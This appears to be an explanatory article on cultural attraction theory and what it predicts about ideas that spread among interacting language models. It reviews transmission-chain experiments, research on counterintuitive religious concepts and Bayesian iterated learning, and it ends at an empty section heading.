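# Which ideas become cultural attractors in populations of interacting language models

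## What is a cultural attractor, and in what sense do language models have culture?

A cultural attractor is a version of an idea, story or practice that successive retellings tend to move toward from many different starting points. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber developed the concept in the 1990s to explain why folktales, rituals and recipes stay recognisable for generations even though people rarely reproduce them exactly. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models increasingly read and rewrite text that other models wrote. Some content fades in these exchanges, and researchers want to know which content keeps returning and why.

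### Culture as transmitted information

Researchers who study cultural evolution usually use "culture" to mean socially learned information, rather than something that belongs to a people, as in "Cornish culture". The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd define it as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation or other social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats this definition as typical of the field. Language models are not a species, so the definition must be broadened to include them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader one, "any type of socially transmitted information", whatever the medium.

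Language models have culture under this definition if the text one model writes changes what another model writes. The definition requires transmission, but not beliefs, understanding or a sense of belonging to a group. Two copies of a model that answer a question identically without reading each other's answers share a disposition, but neither has passed anything on. The definition also doesn't concern the "cultural values" that other researchers look for in models, for example when they ask whether a model answers surveys like a Western respondent.

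### Attraction and selection

Sperber called the original programme an epidemiology of representations. Epidemiologists explain an epidemic by adding up many small events inside and between people, and Sperber proposed to explain culture the same way. One person tells a story they have in mind, a listener forms a slightly different version of it and retells that, and so on. Culture can also be compared to contagious laughter. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that laughter spreads without any pathogen, because the behaviour is already latent in the people who catch it and needs only a trigger. This comparison suits language models well, because their training covers so much human writing that a slight cue can be enough to bring out a sermon or a conspiracy theory.

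In the better-known account of cultural change, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976, culture consists of memes, units that copy themselves from mind to mind much as genes do from parent to offspring. Copying is mostly faithful, errors are random, and some variants become common through selection, because people adopt them and pass them on more often. Attraction changes the variants themselves, because people alter what they receive and tend to alter it in the same direction. Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, imagines someone who has heard only a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* that stops when the wolf eats the child. Selection removes this version if the person never retells it, but the person might also retell it with a happy ending, in which case attraction has restored the familiar tale.

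The happy ending prevails either way, but attraction can also correct errors. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Perfect copyists would repeat the mistake indefinitely, but a student who knows the word writes it correctly without thinking.

Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, used a simulation to test whether this kind of repair could keep a culture stable on its own. They placed 100 items at random in a square where each point represented a possible variant, then replaced the whole population at each step. Each new item took a randomly chosen old item as its input and landed some distance from it, tending toward the centre. No item copied its input faithfully, and all old items were equally likely to be chosen as inputs, yet the population became stable. Because the tendency toward the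 centre was built into the rules, the result shows that attraction can be enough, but not how often it is. How much each of the two processes contributes in real cultures is still disputed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

A cultural attractor is a statistical summary, not a cause. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) compares it to life expectancy, which doesn't cause anyone's death. Sperber's examples of attractors include round numbers and gods that break only a few ordinary expectations. The theory calls the causes factors of attraction, and they may lie in minds or in surroundings. For example, human colour vision keeps the meaning of "red" stable across speakers, and the Qing dynasty kept a hairstyle stable by decreeing that its subjects wear the Manchu braid or die. For language models, candidate factors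 include training, the instructions a model receives and the rules a website uses to rank posts.

Critics have argued that the theory is circular because it explains common ideas by their closeness to an attractor and identifies attractors by which ideas are common. Scott-Phillips and colleagues answer that each use of the concept needs a separate, testable claim about a causal factor. Their answer is sound, and the same standard should apply to work on language models. Saying that models drift toward mysticism because mysticism is an attractor explains nothing until someone identifies a cause and varies it to test its effect.

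### Four meanings of one word

Even supporters of the theory use "attractor" inconsistently. In *What are cultural attractors?*, Buskell (2017) found that they apply it to a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which variants cluster, a variant whose share is growing, and the equilibrium at which a population settles. All four can coincide when transformation is the only force, but they differ once people also choose whom to learn from.

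Buskell demonstrates this with a model of smoking from Claidière and Sperber's *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007). Learners in the model tend to shift their habit toward five or 25 cigarettes a day, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. The population gathers around five and 25 without this preference, but at ten if the preference is strong enough, even though the shifts in habit do not favour ten.

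Here, an attractor is a form toward which retellings tend to change. An idea that becomes common only because popular accounts repeat it is not an attractor in this sense. Perez and colleagues define an attractor as an equilibrium, which they estimate by regression. But each model in their experiments has exactly one text to work from, so choice of source cannot make the two definitions give different results.

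### A small bias over many retellings

A small bias in retelling can greatly change a collection of texts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each time a model retells a text, a plain text turns mystical with probability 0.02 and a mystical text turns plain with probability 0.005. If *m* is the mystical share of a large collection, the share after one more retelling is 0.995*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*). The share stops changing when as many texts turn plain as turn mystical, so 0.005*m* = 0.02(1 − *m*), which gives *m* = 0.02/0.025, or 80%. If all the texts start out plain, the mystical share after *n* retellings is 0.8(1 − 0.975ⁿ).

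| Retellings | Mystical share, all texts plain at the start | Mystical share, all texts mystical at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 96% |
| 30 | 43% | 89% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator who checked 50 single retellings of plain texts would expect to find one that had turned mystical, and more than a third of the time would find none. But in a long-running exchange, the same model would produce mostly mystical texts. The exchange also ends with the same mix of the two whether it starts with plain or mystical texts, although individual texts keep changing in both directions.

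Claidière and colleagues published a similar calculation for the word "data". In their invented community, hearing the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" leads people to say "day-ta" far more than the reverse, because "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. "Day-ta" rises from 0.1% of utterances to a stable 86%.

Selection can overturn such a result. Suppose the texts now circulate on a website, where models are 10% more likely to pick up and retell any given plain text than any given mystical one. With the same two probabilities, the long-run mystical share falls from 80% to about 21%, even though individual retellings lean toward mysticism as strongly as before. Counting the texts on the site is therefore an unreliable way to measure how the models transform text.

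### Models, agents and their files

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model can then continue almost any kind of document in almost any voice. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further using sample dialogues, ratings of answers and automatically graded tasks, which gives the model its assistant character.

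After that the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. It computes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can use at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that someone has supplied. The choice of words is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different retellings.

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web or publishing a post, and adds the results to the context window. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the program saves in one session and loads in another. A persona file describes the agent's identity and how it should behave, and the program loads it every time the agent runs. If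 an agent can edit its own persona file, whatever it writes there becomes part of its instructions in later runs.

### Where an idea can persist

The running conversation is the most temporary place. Each message stays in the context window and influences the next one, so a theme can build up over dozens of turns, but it disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. This kind of change doesn't require any learning in the weights. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports chains of 100 model-to-model steps in which the weights never changed, so any drift was in the text that the models passed on.

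Stored files and public posts last longer. A memory note carries an idea into the same agent's later sessions, and a post on Moltbook, a social network for agents, can carry it to agents that had no part in the original exchange. Neither changes the underlying model, so deleting the notes and posts would remove the idea, except for any tendency the model already had to produce it.

Ideas last longest in a model's weights, but they get there only through retraining, for instance when developers train a new model on web pages that agents have written. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed ten generations of such retraining in five separate runs. The differences between the runs shrank by more than half, from 0.042 to 0.019 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. All five ended with similar grammar, with mostly subject–verb–object sentences, regular word forms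 and a narrower range of constructions. The runs were similar from the start, so they are a weak test of whether models converge from distant starting points. They also concern grammar rather than beliefs.

### The transmission chain

Researchers observe attraction directly by using transmission chains, a method that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised in his 1932 book *Remembering*. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a page from the experiment software package Dallinger, Bartlett had people recall the same material repeatedly or pass it from one person to the next, and the material gradually took on features of the participants' own culture. In the usual form today, the first participant receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compares this to the game of broken telephone. Bartlett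 suggested that people simplify a story, sharpen certain details and fit the rest to what they already know. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* draws a parallel between those changes and the behaviour of models that turn images into text and text back into images.

Perez and colleagues gave a language model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh instance of the model with the same task, and repeated this step 50 times. For each model and task, they ran 20 starting texts five times each. In many cases, the properties of the texts late in the chain differed significantly from those after a single step, as the invented example predicts.

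Chains of people and chains of models measure slightly different things. Bartlett's participants worked from memory, so forgetting caused some of the changes. In the experiments of Perez and colleagues, each model has the whole preceding text in its context window, so forgetting doesn't explain what it drops or adds. The method has spread well beyond stories. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists chains of models that researchers have used to study cooperation and invented languages, and adds its own to test how well agents pass on knowledge of unfamiliar tasks.

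In a standard chain, every participant must pass something on. No one can hear the grim version of *Little Red Riding Hood* and never repeat it, so the chain isolates transformation from selection. This rule also makes the chain unlike most social life. Critics object that people commonly learn from several others instead of one predecessor. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concedes this point but defends simple designs as a way to isolate a single variable. An agent on a public network is even less like a participant in a laboratory chain, because it may load dozens of posts into its context window and reply to one of them or to none.

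## Which ideas does the cognitive science of religion expect to spread among people?

Cultural attraction theory doesn't specify in advance which ideas will become attractors. For religious ideas, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer built on Sperber's work in the 1990s and proposed that people best remember and pass on concepts that break one or two basic expectations about the kind of thing they describe but meet the rest, such as a tree that listens to conversations. These "minimally counterintuitive" concepts became a central topic in the cognitive science of religion, which explains religious ideas by the ordinary workings of human minds.

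Experiments partly support the prediction. People often remember such concepts better than ordinary ones, but the advantage depends on the material and the setting, and they find the concepts hard to believe. To explain why some memorable beings become gods while others stay in fairy tales, researchers also point to the influence of other people, especially those who visibly act on what they say they believe.

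### Breaking one expectation and keeping the rest

Someone who learns only that a pangolin is an animal can infer that it eats, grows, has young of its own kind and will die. Boyer argues that such inferences come from a few broad categories, including person, animal, plant, artefact and natural object. Each category brings expectations about physics, biology or psychology, and children acquire many of these early. Four-month-old babies already expect that one solid object can't pass through another, according to *Memory and Mystery* (Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues, 2006).

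A concept can break these expectations in two ways, which *Melting lizards and crying mailboxes* (Banerjee, Haque and Spelke, 2013) calls breaches and transfers. A lizard that can never die breaches an expectation about living things. A mailbox that cries because it is sad has a psychological property transferred from another category.

Violating one expectation about a category makes people pay attention, and they can still use their other expectations about the category to reason about the concept. For example, a ghost is a person who can walk through walls. Listeners can predict that an angry ghost will remember who wronged it without being told that ghosts have memories. Banerjee and colleagues contrast this with a virgin, liquid mother who never thinks about goals. She would also attract attention, but listeners could predict almost nothing about her and would struggle to keep her in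 mind.

Boyer describes religious concepts as parasitic on ordinary ones. In *Religious Ontologies and the Bounds of Sense*, he suggests that only a limited "catalogue" of supernatural ideas is likely to succeed, and that anthropologists can check whether the same types recur in different cultures.

"Counterintuitive" has a narrower meaning here than "strange". As Beebe and Duffy explain in *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts*, a dog that never needs to eat is counterintuitive because it breaks an expectation about animals in general, whereas a dog that meows is only strange, since plenty of animals meow. Norenzayan and colleagues likewise classed a house made of gingerbread as merely bizarre. If people remembered bizarre things as well as counterintuitive ones, surprise alone could explain the memory advantage, and Boyer's categories would add nothing.

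### How researchers score a concept

The psychologist Justin Barrett turned Boyer's idea into a scoring scheme, which Barrett, Burdett and Porter describe in *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales*. A coder names the object in one word, such as "tree", decides which general category it belongs to, and adds a point for each transfer and each breach. The coder adds another point for a violation if it breaks a universal rule, for instance because it holds only at certain times.

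| Concept | Category | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree that grows and needs water | Living thing | None | 0 |
| A tree that listens and speaks | Living thing | A mind, transferred from persons | 1 |
| A dead woman who comes back to life and takes off her head, but only at night | Person | Two breaches of biology, and one of consistency because they happen only at night | 3 |

Coders always choose the simplest reading. A tree that listens and speaks scores one violation, because the scheme counts having a mind as a single violation. Otherwise, each violation counts separately, so an invisible ladder scores one, and a ladder that is also intangible scores two. But coders would treat an invisible, intangible brick that passes through solid objects as vapour in the shape of a brick, because that reading needs fewer violations. An ordinary dead woman scores zero, since people expect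 one another to die.

Barrett and colleagues had two coders apply the scheme to 73 folktales from around the world. Twenty tales contained nothing counterintuitive, and 79% of the rest contained one or two counterintuitive objects. The coders found 116 such objects: 108 scored one, seven scored two and one scored three. They briefly disagreed about a tale of cannibalism, then decided that eating one's own species is shocking but breaks no basic expectation.

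These low scores fit Boyer's prediction, but the scoring rules account for some of them. Sixty-nine of the objects were animals with human minds, and such an animal gets one point however many human abilities it has. All the tales had survived long enough for someone to write them down. Without forgotten tales for comparison, the scores can't show that having few violations helped a tale survive. *Measuring Counterintuitiveness in Supernatural Agent Dream Imagery* found that most counterintuitive objects in a collection of Hindu dream reports also scored one. Dreams haven't passed through generations of storytellers, so the pattern may partly reflect what people imagine in the first place.

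### Experiments on memory

In *Spreading non-natural concepts*, Barrett and Nyhof (2001) describe an experiment with 52 students in which counterintuitive items survived retelling better than bizarre or ordinary ones. They used a three-step chain, and participants at each step typed out a story from memory after about two minutes. The story described an ambassador's visit to a museum on another planet, with 18 exhibits divided equally among physical objects, plants and animals, and beings with minds. Each exhibit had an ordinary, bizarre or counterintuitive property. In a separate experiment, 48 students also recalled counterintuitive items in unfamiliar folk stories better than mundane ones. Researchers later looked for the same bias in ChatGPT's retelling of a creation myth.

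Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, ran five recall studies in France, Gabon and Nepal. They used concepts built like religious ones but not taken from any religion the participants knew. People again recalled violations of the general categories best. According to Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan (2016), in *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content*, the first experiment had only 18 participants and an estimated effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Willard and colleagues repeated the test on 89 students using Boyer and Ramble's museum story. After five minutes, the students recalled an average of 3.3 of the 12 counterintuitive items and 2.3 of the 12 ordinary ones, an effect of 0.57.

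Banerjee and colleagues directly tested Boyer's proposed upper limit on the number of violations by studying what children aged seven to nine remembered from a story. In the first experiment, an experimenter read 42 children a story about exploring a new neighbourhood. Half of the 12 things in the story had one counterintuitive property. A second version swapped which things had these properties, so the choice of nouns couldn't explain the result. The children recalled 65% of the counterintuitive things and 49% of the ordinary ones. A week later, the 36 children reached by phone recalled 54% and 43%. Things with two violations also had an advantage in the second experiment, but things with three had none in the third. These results show only where the limit lies for children listening to one kind of story.

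The children remembered 74% of the things with breaches and only 52% of those with transfers, yet the most common counterintuitive character in the folktales was a talking animal, which is a transfer. The transfers in the children's story were less natural, such as an icicle that sings and a hammer that breathes underwater. A talking fox may be easier to reason about than either, because people already think foxes have some kind of mind.

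### Lists, fairy tales and an awkward result

Norenzayan and colleagues gave students lists of 18 two-word items instead of a story. They made the ordinary and counterintuitive items from the same words, so "closing door" and "thirsty cat" became "thirsty door" and "closing cat". The 94 students whose results they analysed recalled the ordinary items better. On mixed lists, average scores were 63% for ordinary items and 54% for counterintuitive ones after three minutes, and 28% and 22% after a week.

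Barrett objected that many phrases of this sort read as obscure metaphors or don't form a concept at all. According to Beebe and Duffy, Barrett's examples included "Solidifying Lady" and "Sobbing Oak". The objection has some force, since people can't reason about a thirsty door unless they can imagine one. But it narrows the theory, because a violation then helps memory only when the surrounding text gives readers a way to reason about it.

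The same experiment produced a different result for whole lists. Each student saw a list with none, five, nine or 13 counterintuitive items. After a week, students who had seen the list with five remembered more of it than the average for the other three lists, though the difference was only borderline significant. Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that a few counterintuitive items may help people remember a whole set of ideas, including the ordinary ones.

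They then looked for this mixture in the fairy tales of the Brothers Grimm. Their rough measure of popularity was the number of web search results for each of the 200 tales, which ranged from 12 for "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies" to 34,430 for "Cinderella". They compared 21 popular tales with 21 obscure ones of similar length. Of the tales with two or three counterintuitive elements, 76.5% were in the popular group, compared with 30% of tales with fewer and 33% of tales with more. The number of merely bizarre elements made no difference.

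*Little Red Riding Hood* fits the pattern because it has a talking wolf and two people who come out of the wolf's belly alive. Their escape is part of the happy ending that Sperber imagined a reteller restoring.

The Grimm study includes forgotten tales, which the folktale survey lacked, but its evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Norenzayan and colleagues chose the range of two to three counterintuitive elements after seeing where the popular tales clustered, then tested it on the same 42 tales. The number of web results for a tale also depends on whether publishers and film studios chose to promote it.

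### Remembering a concept and changing it

Most of these experiments measure which items survive, so they are evidence of selection rather than attraction. Evidence of attraction would be people changing the items as they pass them on, for example by giving an ordinary tree the ability to listen, or by removing all but one of the powers of a tree that had many impossible ones.

There is some evidence of the second kind of change, in which a heavily counterintuitive concept loses violations when people use it. Norenzayan and colleagues cite experiments by Barrett and Frank Keil in which people reasoned about God as if he were human, even when this contradicted their stated theology. Boyer similarly distinguishes the gods of learned theology, who can have many impossible properties at once, from the simpler gods of everyday religion.

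In Bartlett's original chains, by contrast, British students retold a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and the ghosts gradually disappeared over successive retellings. The tale came from a culture unfamiliar to the students, and they also replaced other unfamiliar details with familiar ones. Whether people keep or drop a story's supernatural parts may therefore depend on how familiar they are with that kind of story.

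### Why most impossible things never become religious

Boyer and Barrett hold that a concept with a violation will succeed only if it also has inferential potential, meaning that people can use it to explain events, predict them or tell interesting stories. Beebe and Duffy collect examples from Boyer and Barrett's writings of concepts that would score low but appear in no known religion, such as an invisible sofa and a shaman who can see only 30 seconds into the future. Boyer also imagines ancestral spirits who notice everything people do and instantly forget it. Such concepts are of little use for telling stories or dealing with worries.

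Ideas about beings with minds give people a lot to reason about. If an invisible ancestor knows and cares about a theft, people can ask what the ancestor will do next, whom it will punish and how to calm it. All but two of the 116 counterintuitive objects in the folktale survey were agents in the psychological sense, meaning they had minds or acted toward goals. In recall experiments in the UK and China, people more readily remembered concepts that resembled supernatural agents.

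But inferential potential may be the main reason these ideas spread. Beebe and Duffy tested this by adapting Barrett and Nyhof's designs. In their first experiment, 54 students in three successive groups retold a story about exhibits that were morally good, bad or neutral. One bad exhibit was a being that could remember only a few things and chose those it could use to exploit others. Bad items survived best at every step, and good ones did better than neutral ones. Participants changed the moral character of only six of the 248 items they recalled, so moral content had far more effect on which items survived than on whether they changed.

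Later experiments compared counterintuitiveness with moral content, and then with existential worries such as death and disease. Moral content and existential worries improved recall, but counterintuitiveness had no overall effect. The first comparison involved 105 students, so it could have missed a small effect. Willard and colleagues found a difference of only 0.19 standard deviations using short science news stories. Still, the idea of a god who punishes thieves may spread more because the god punishes than because it is invisible.

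### Deep expectations or simple surprise?

Boyer's categories are supposed to be part of how every human mind develops, which is why the same supernatural ideas should appeal everywhere. The anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and the psychologist Aiyana Willard argue that the theory leaves unclear how the early expectations tied to these categories combine with what people learn later. On an alternative view, people build flexible expectations from experience and remember whatever violates them, so a pink elephant and an invisible elephant differ only in how surprising they are.

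The two views are hard to compare because researchers define "counterintuitive" differently. *What is counterintuitive*, a 2013 paper by Yvan Russell and Fernand Gobet, observes that the word's precise meaning seems to vary with every author and study.

The views make different predictions about familiar ideas. If surprise explains the memory advantage, the advantage should fade as a concept becomes commonplace. Magnets and helium balloons break ordinary expectations about objects, but adults hardly notice. Someone who grew up where everyone says trees can listen might find a listening tree equally unremarkable. In that case, the memory advantage could help a religion get started but couldn't explain why it lasts for centuries.

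Willard and colleagues tested this indirectly. They measured how readily students attribute minds and feelings to animals, nature and machines, assuming that those who do so more readily would find a crying mailbox less surprising. These students remembered humanlike objects worse in the first two experiments, and in the third the effect appeared only after a week. However, they also remembered some ordinary items worse, which may point to a more general difference in memory. The experiments compared different people and didn't follow anyone as an idea became familiar.

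In two studies by Justin Gregory and Tyler Greenway in the UK and China, people recalled familiar counterintuitive concepts better than unfamiliar ones, which is nearly the opposite result. Beebe and Duffy doubt that all the familiar items were really counterintuitive, since they included a hovering balloon and a Venus flytrap that grabs. Researchers still don't know what happens to a counterintuitive idea's advantage in memory once everyone has heard it.

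### From memory to belief

Religious people remember their gods, but they also pray to them, give up time and money for them, and sometimes die for them. Willard and colleagues therefore asked 283 students across three experiments how believable they found ordinary and counterintuitive items. With Boyer and Ramble's museum story, ordinary items scored 6.6 on a seven-point scale and counterintuitive ones 3.5. The gap didn't shrink after a week, although by then the students had read the items three times and recalled them twice.

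The third experiment used short science news items, because nobody expects to believe a story about an alien museum. The gap was smaller, at 4.8 against 3.2, but still large. Students bet an average of 61 cents on each ordinary story and 37 cents on each counterintuitive one. They found the invented counterintuitive stories more believable than the real ones, so they weren't simply spotting fakes. Being counterintuitive makes a concept stand out, but it also gives people a reason to reject it.

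The advantage of memorable ideas is a content bias, a tendency to keep or pass on an idea because of its content. To explain why people believe ideas as well as remember them, researchers add context biases, which depend on who holds an idea or how many people do. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution and culture, proposed one for claims that listeners can't check. People have many reasons to mislead others, so a cautious learner should look for actions that speakers would be unlikely to take unless they believed what they said. Henrich calls these actions credibility-enhancing displays. Examples include eating a mushroom after saying it is safe and paying a tithe to one's religion. Martyrdom is the extreme case, and it is strong evidence that the martyr believed the religion, though not that the religion is true.

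In their fourth experiment, Willard and colleagues gave about 70 students five one-dollar coins each. Students could keep the coins or bet them on news stories, doubling their money on the true ones. An actor posing as another student spoke in favour of either the counterintuitive stories or the ordinary ones. Sometimes he bet all five dollars on them, and sometimes he bet nothing. Students who saw him bet wagered an average of $3.65, compared with $1.96 for those who only heard his opinion. His bets raised the odds that a student would bet on the same stories nearly sevenfold, though the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 25. His bets had this effect for both kinds of story.

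The comparison may exaggerate the power of a display. Part of the difference could come from listeners distrusting an actor who praises a story and then keeps his money. The experimenters also measured belief only before the conversation, and afterwards measured only bets and opinions of the actor, so a student might follow a confident stranger's bets without coming to believe that objects can teleport. The same distinction between repeating an idea and believing it applies to Crustafarianism, a religion that appeared on Moltbook.

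### The Zeus problem

Mickey Mouse is minimally counterintuitive because he is a talking animal, but nobody worships him. Critics of Boyer's theory first raised this objection as the Mickey Mouse problem. One possible reply is that everyone knows a cartoonist invented Mickey. In 2010, Will Gervais and Henrich avoided that reply by asking about Zeus instead. Zeus is about as counterintuitive as the Christian God, people have known his stories for well over two thousand years, and cities once sacrificed to him. Yet Christians who remember those stories don't feel drawn to worship him.

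The idea of Zeus has the same content now as in antiquity, so a content bias alone can't explain why people stopped believing in him, but context biases can. A modern child hears about Zeus from people who treat him as a character in a story, and about God from parents who may pray, fast and give money. Prestige can add to the effect if children learn especially from people others respect.

Conformity can keep two neighbouring communities committed to different gods even when both gods are equally memorable. In an invented example, each member of a new generation asks three randomly chosen elders about a god and adopts the majority view. If a share *p* of the elders believe, then the next generation's share is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that at least two of the three are believers. A community that starts with 60% believers has about 65% in the next generation and 97% after five generations.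 A community that starts with 40% believers in the same god falls to 3% after five.

Foreign gods can still have some appeal. Norenzayan and colleagues mention experiments in which reminders of death strengthened people's belief in supernatural beings, even those from another culture, such as a supernatural Buddha for Christians. Personal need can apparently make up for part of a god's lack of local support.

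## Why should repeated exchange between language models favour some ideas?

Memory, emotion and the example of committed believers affect which religious ideas spread among people. Language models have none of these in the same form, but their exchanges could favour some ideas for other reasons. Models learn from text that human preferences have shaped, and post-training adds more preferences. In a conversation, each output becomes part of the next input. The prompt limits how much a retelling can change, and votes, feeds and human readers influence which texts other models see.

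A mathematical theory called Bayesian iterated learning explains how even a weak preference can come to dominate.

### Learners who learn from learners

In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish analysed this process in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). They assumed that learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

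P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as which language the previous speaker uses, and *d* is the data, such as something that speaker said. The prior, P(*h*), is the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees the data. P(*d* | *h*) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*d*) is how likely the data are overall. The result, P(*h* | *d*), is the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limits on working memory, so a prior need not be innate or a conscious belief.

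The long-run outcome depends on whether learners are samplers, who choose each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, or maximisers, who always choose the most probable one.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner's prior for A is 60%. The languages use the same word for half of all objects, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Each learner hears the previous speaker name one object. If both languages use the same word for that object, the probability of A stays at 60%. If the words differ, hearing A's word raises the probability to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.02), or about 97%, and hearing B's word lowers it to about 7%.

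| | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a speaker of B is followed by a speaker of A | 36% | 52.5% |
| Chance that a speaker of A is followed by a speaker of B | 24% | 2.5% |
| Long-run share of A | 60% | 95% |

The samplers end up with a 60% share for A, matching their prior. The maximisers choose A whenever the evidence is uninformative, so a speaker of A loses the language only through a mistake about a disputed object. They would reach the same 95% share with any prior for A above 50% and below 95%, even 51%.

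The prior outweighs the first speaker's words because it affects every learner's choice, while those words enter the chain only once. In Kalish (2007), people learned mathematical relationships from one another's answers, and their chains moved toward the learners' biases, as predicted.

The theory assumes that learners share a prior and get evidence only from their predecessors. Evidence from the world can keep a chain of learners from drifting. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* describes an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player, and the chains improved almost as much as individuals with unlimited lives. Playing the game soon exposes a bad tip because someone who follows it loses a life, but a false claim about the spirit world may never be tested in a comparable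 way.

### Do language models behave like these learners?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to infer GPT-4's priors. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between one and the predicted lifespan, and the model made a new prediction from that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The results resembled human priors for lifespans, coin flips and the strength of causes, although they could compare the last two only by eye with published graphs.

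For coin flips, GPT-4's answers clustered near "always heads" and "always tails", as people's answers had in similar experiments. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that this pattern could arise without any belief in biased coins. Suppose a model sees seven heads in ten flips and repeats that proportion, predicting 70 heads in the next 100. The program then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the model again repeats the proportion it sees. The number of heads varies randomly from round to round until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. A chain that starts with seven heads ends at "always heads" 70% of the time.

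Cui and Yu started chains from different values, because a chain that reveals the model's prior should end in the same place wherever it starts. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting value, roughly as expected if it were simply repeating its input. Two Claude models settled around equal numbers of heads and tails wherever they began. In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar results from different starts. The test also applies to cultural attractors, because an exchange may reach an extreme result by accident.

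Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that if models are maximisers, a long chain ends at a hypothesis that the prior favours over its close alternatives. They then gave models a puzzle about which of five objects turned on a light. Each model inferred a rule from a few examples and wrote new examples for the next model. Over successive steps, the models' probabilities concentrated on a single rule.

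In one version, Ren and colleagues renamed an object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models favour rules in which the screen was off, and the preference grew along the chain. It grew more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence about the true rule.

Models seem to act more like samplers on some tasks and more like maximisers on others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could state the correct proportions when asked to describe them. In three other model families, versions trained to follow instructions were worse at this kind of task than versions without that training. Jang and colleagues didn't study chains, but their results suggest that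 post-training could make models exaggerate a shared preference instead of just reproducing it.

Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because they doubt that models have priors in the way people do. They define an attractor as an equilibrium, which requires no assumption about what a model believes. The screen experiment gives another reason for caution. Adding one sentence was enough to change what the models favoured, so if models have priors, those priors depend on both the model and its prompt.

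### Preferences from human text and post-training

A base model, which has had no post-training, should pick up many human tendencies from human writing. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Newer base models predicted people's responses better than older ones. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison, but the average difference was only 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions. Within the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Post-trained models therefore seem to keep much of what they learned about human behaviour, though these experiments didn't measure their taste in stories.

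Earlier selection also shaped human writing. People forgot some tales, and nobody wrote down others. A model can learn from the memorable tales that remain, even if it doesn't have a human memory.

Some preferences have no such obvious source in human writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story". Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common as in a collection of contemporary novels. They then searched the public training data for one of the models, OLMo 3. Lighthouses, Elias and nine other words common in the models' stories were rare in its pre-training data, and only 3.9% of its post-training stories contained any of them. That share rose from 3% in the first stage of post-training to 11%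 in the last.

Post-training therefore seems the more likely source, but it isn't clear why it would favour lighthouses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people who rate models' answers tend to prefer familiar text, which narrows what models write. This could explain why the stories are so alike, but lighthouse keepers called Elias are hardly familiar from published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training may favour inoffensive stories over the adult content and copyrighted characters elsewhere in the data, but they haven't tested this by retraining a model. Perez and colleagues have more direct evidence that training matters. They found that further training could move an attractor and change its strength.

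### Feedback and the prompt

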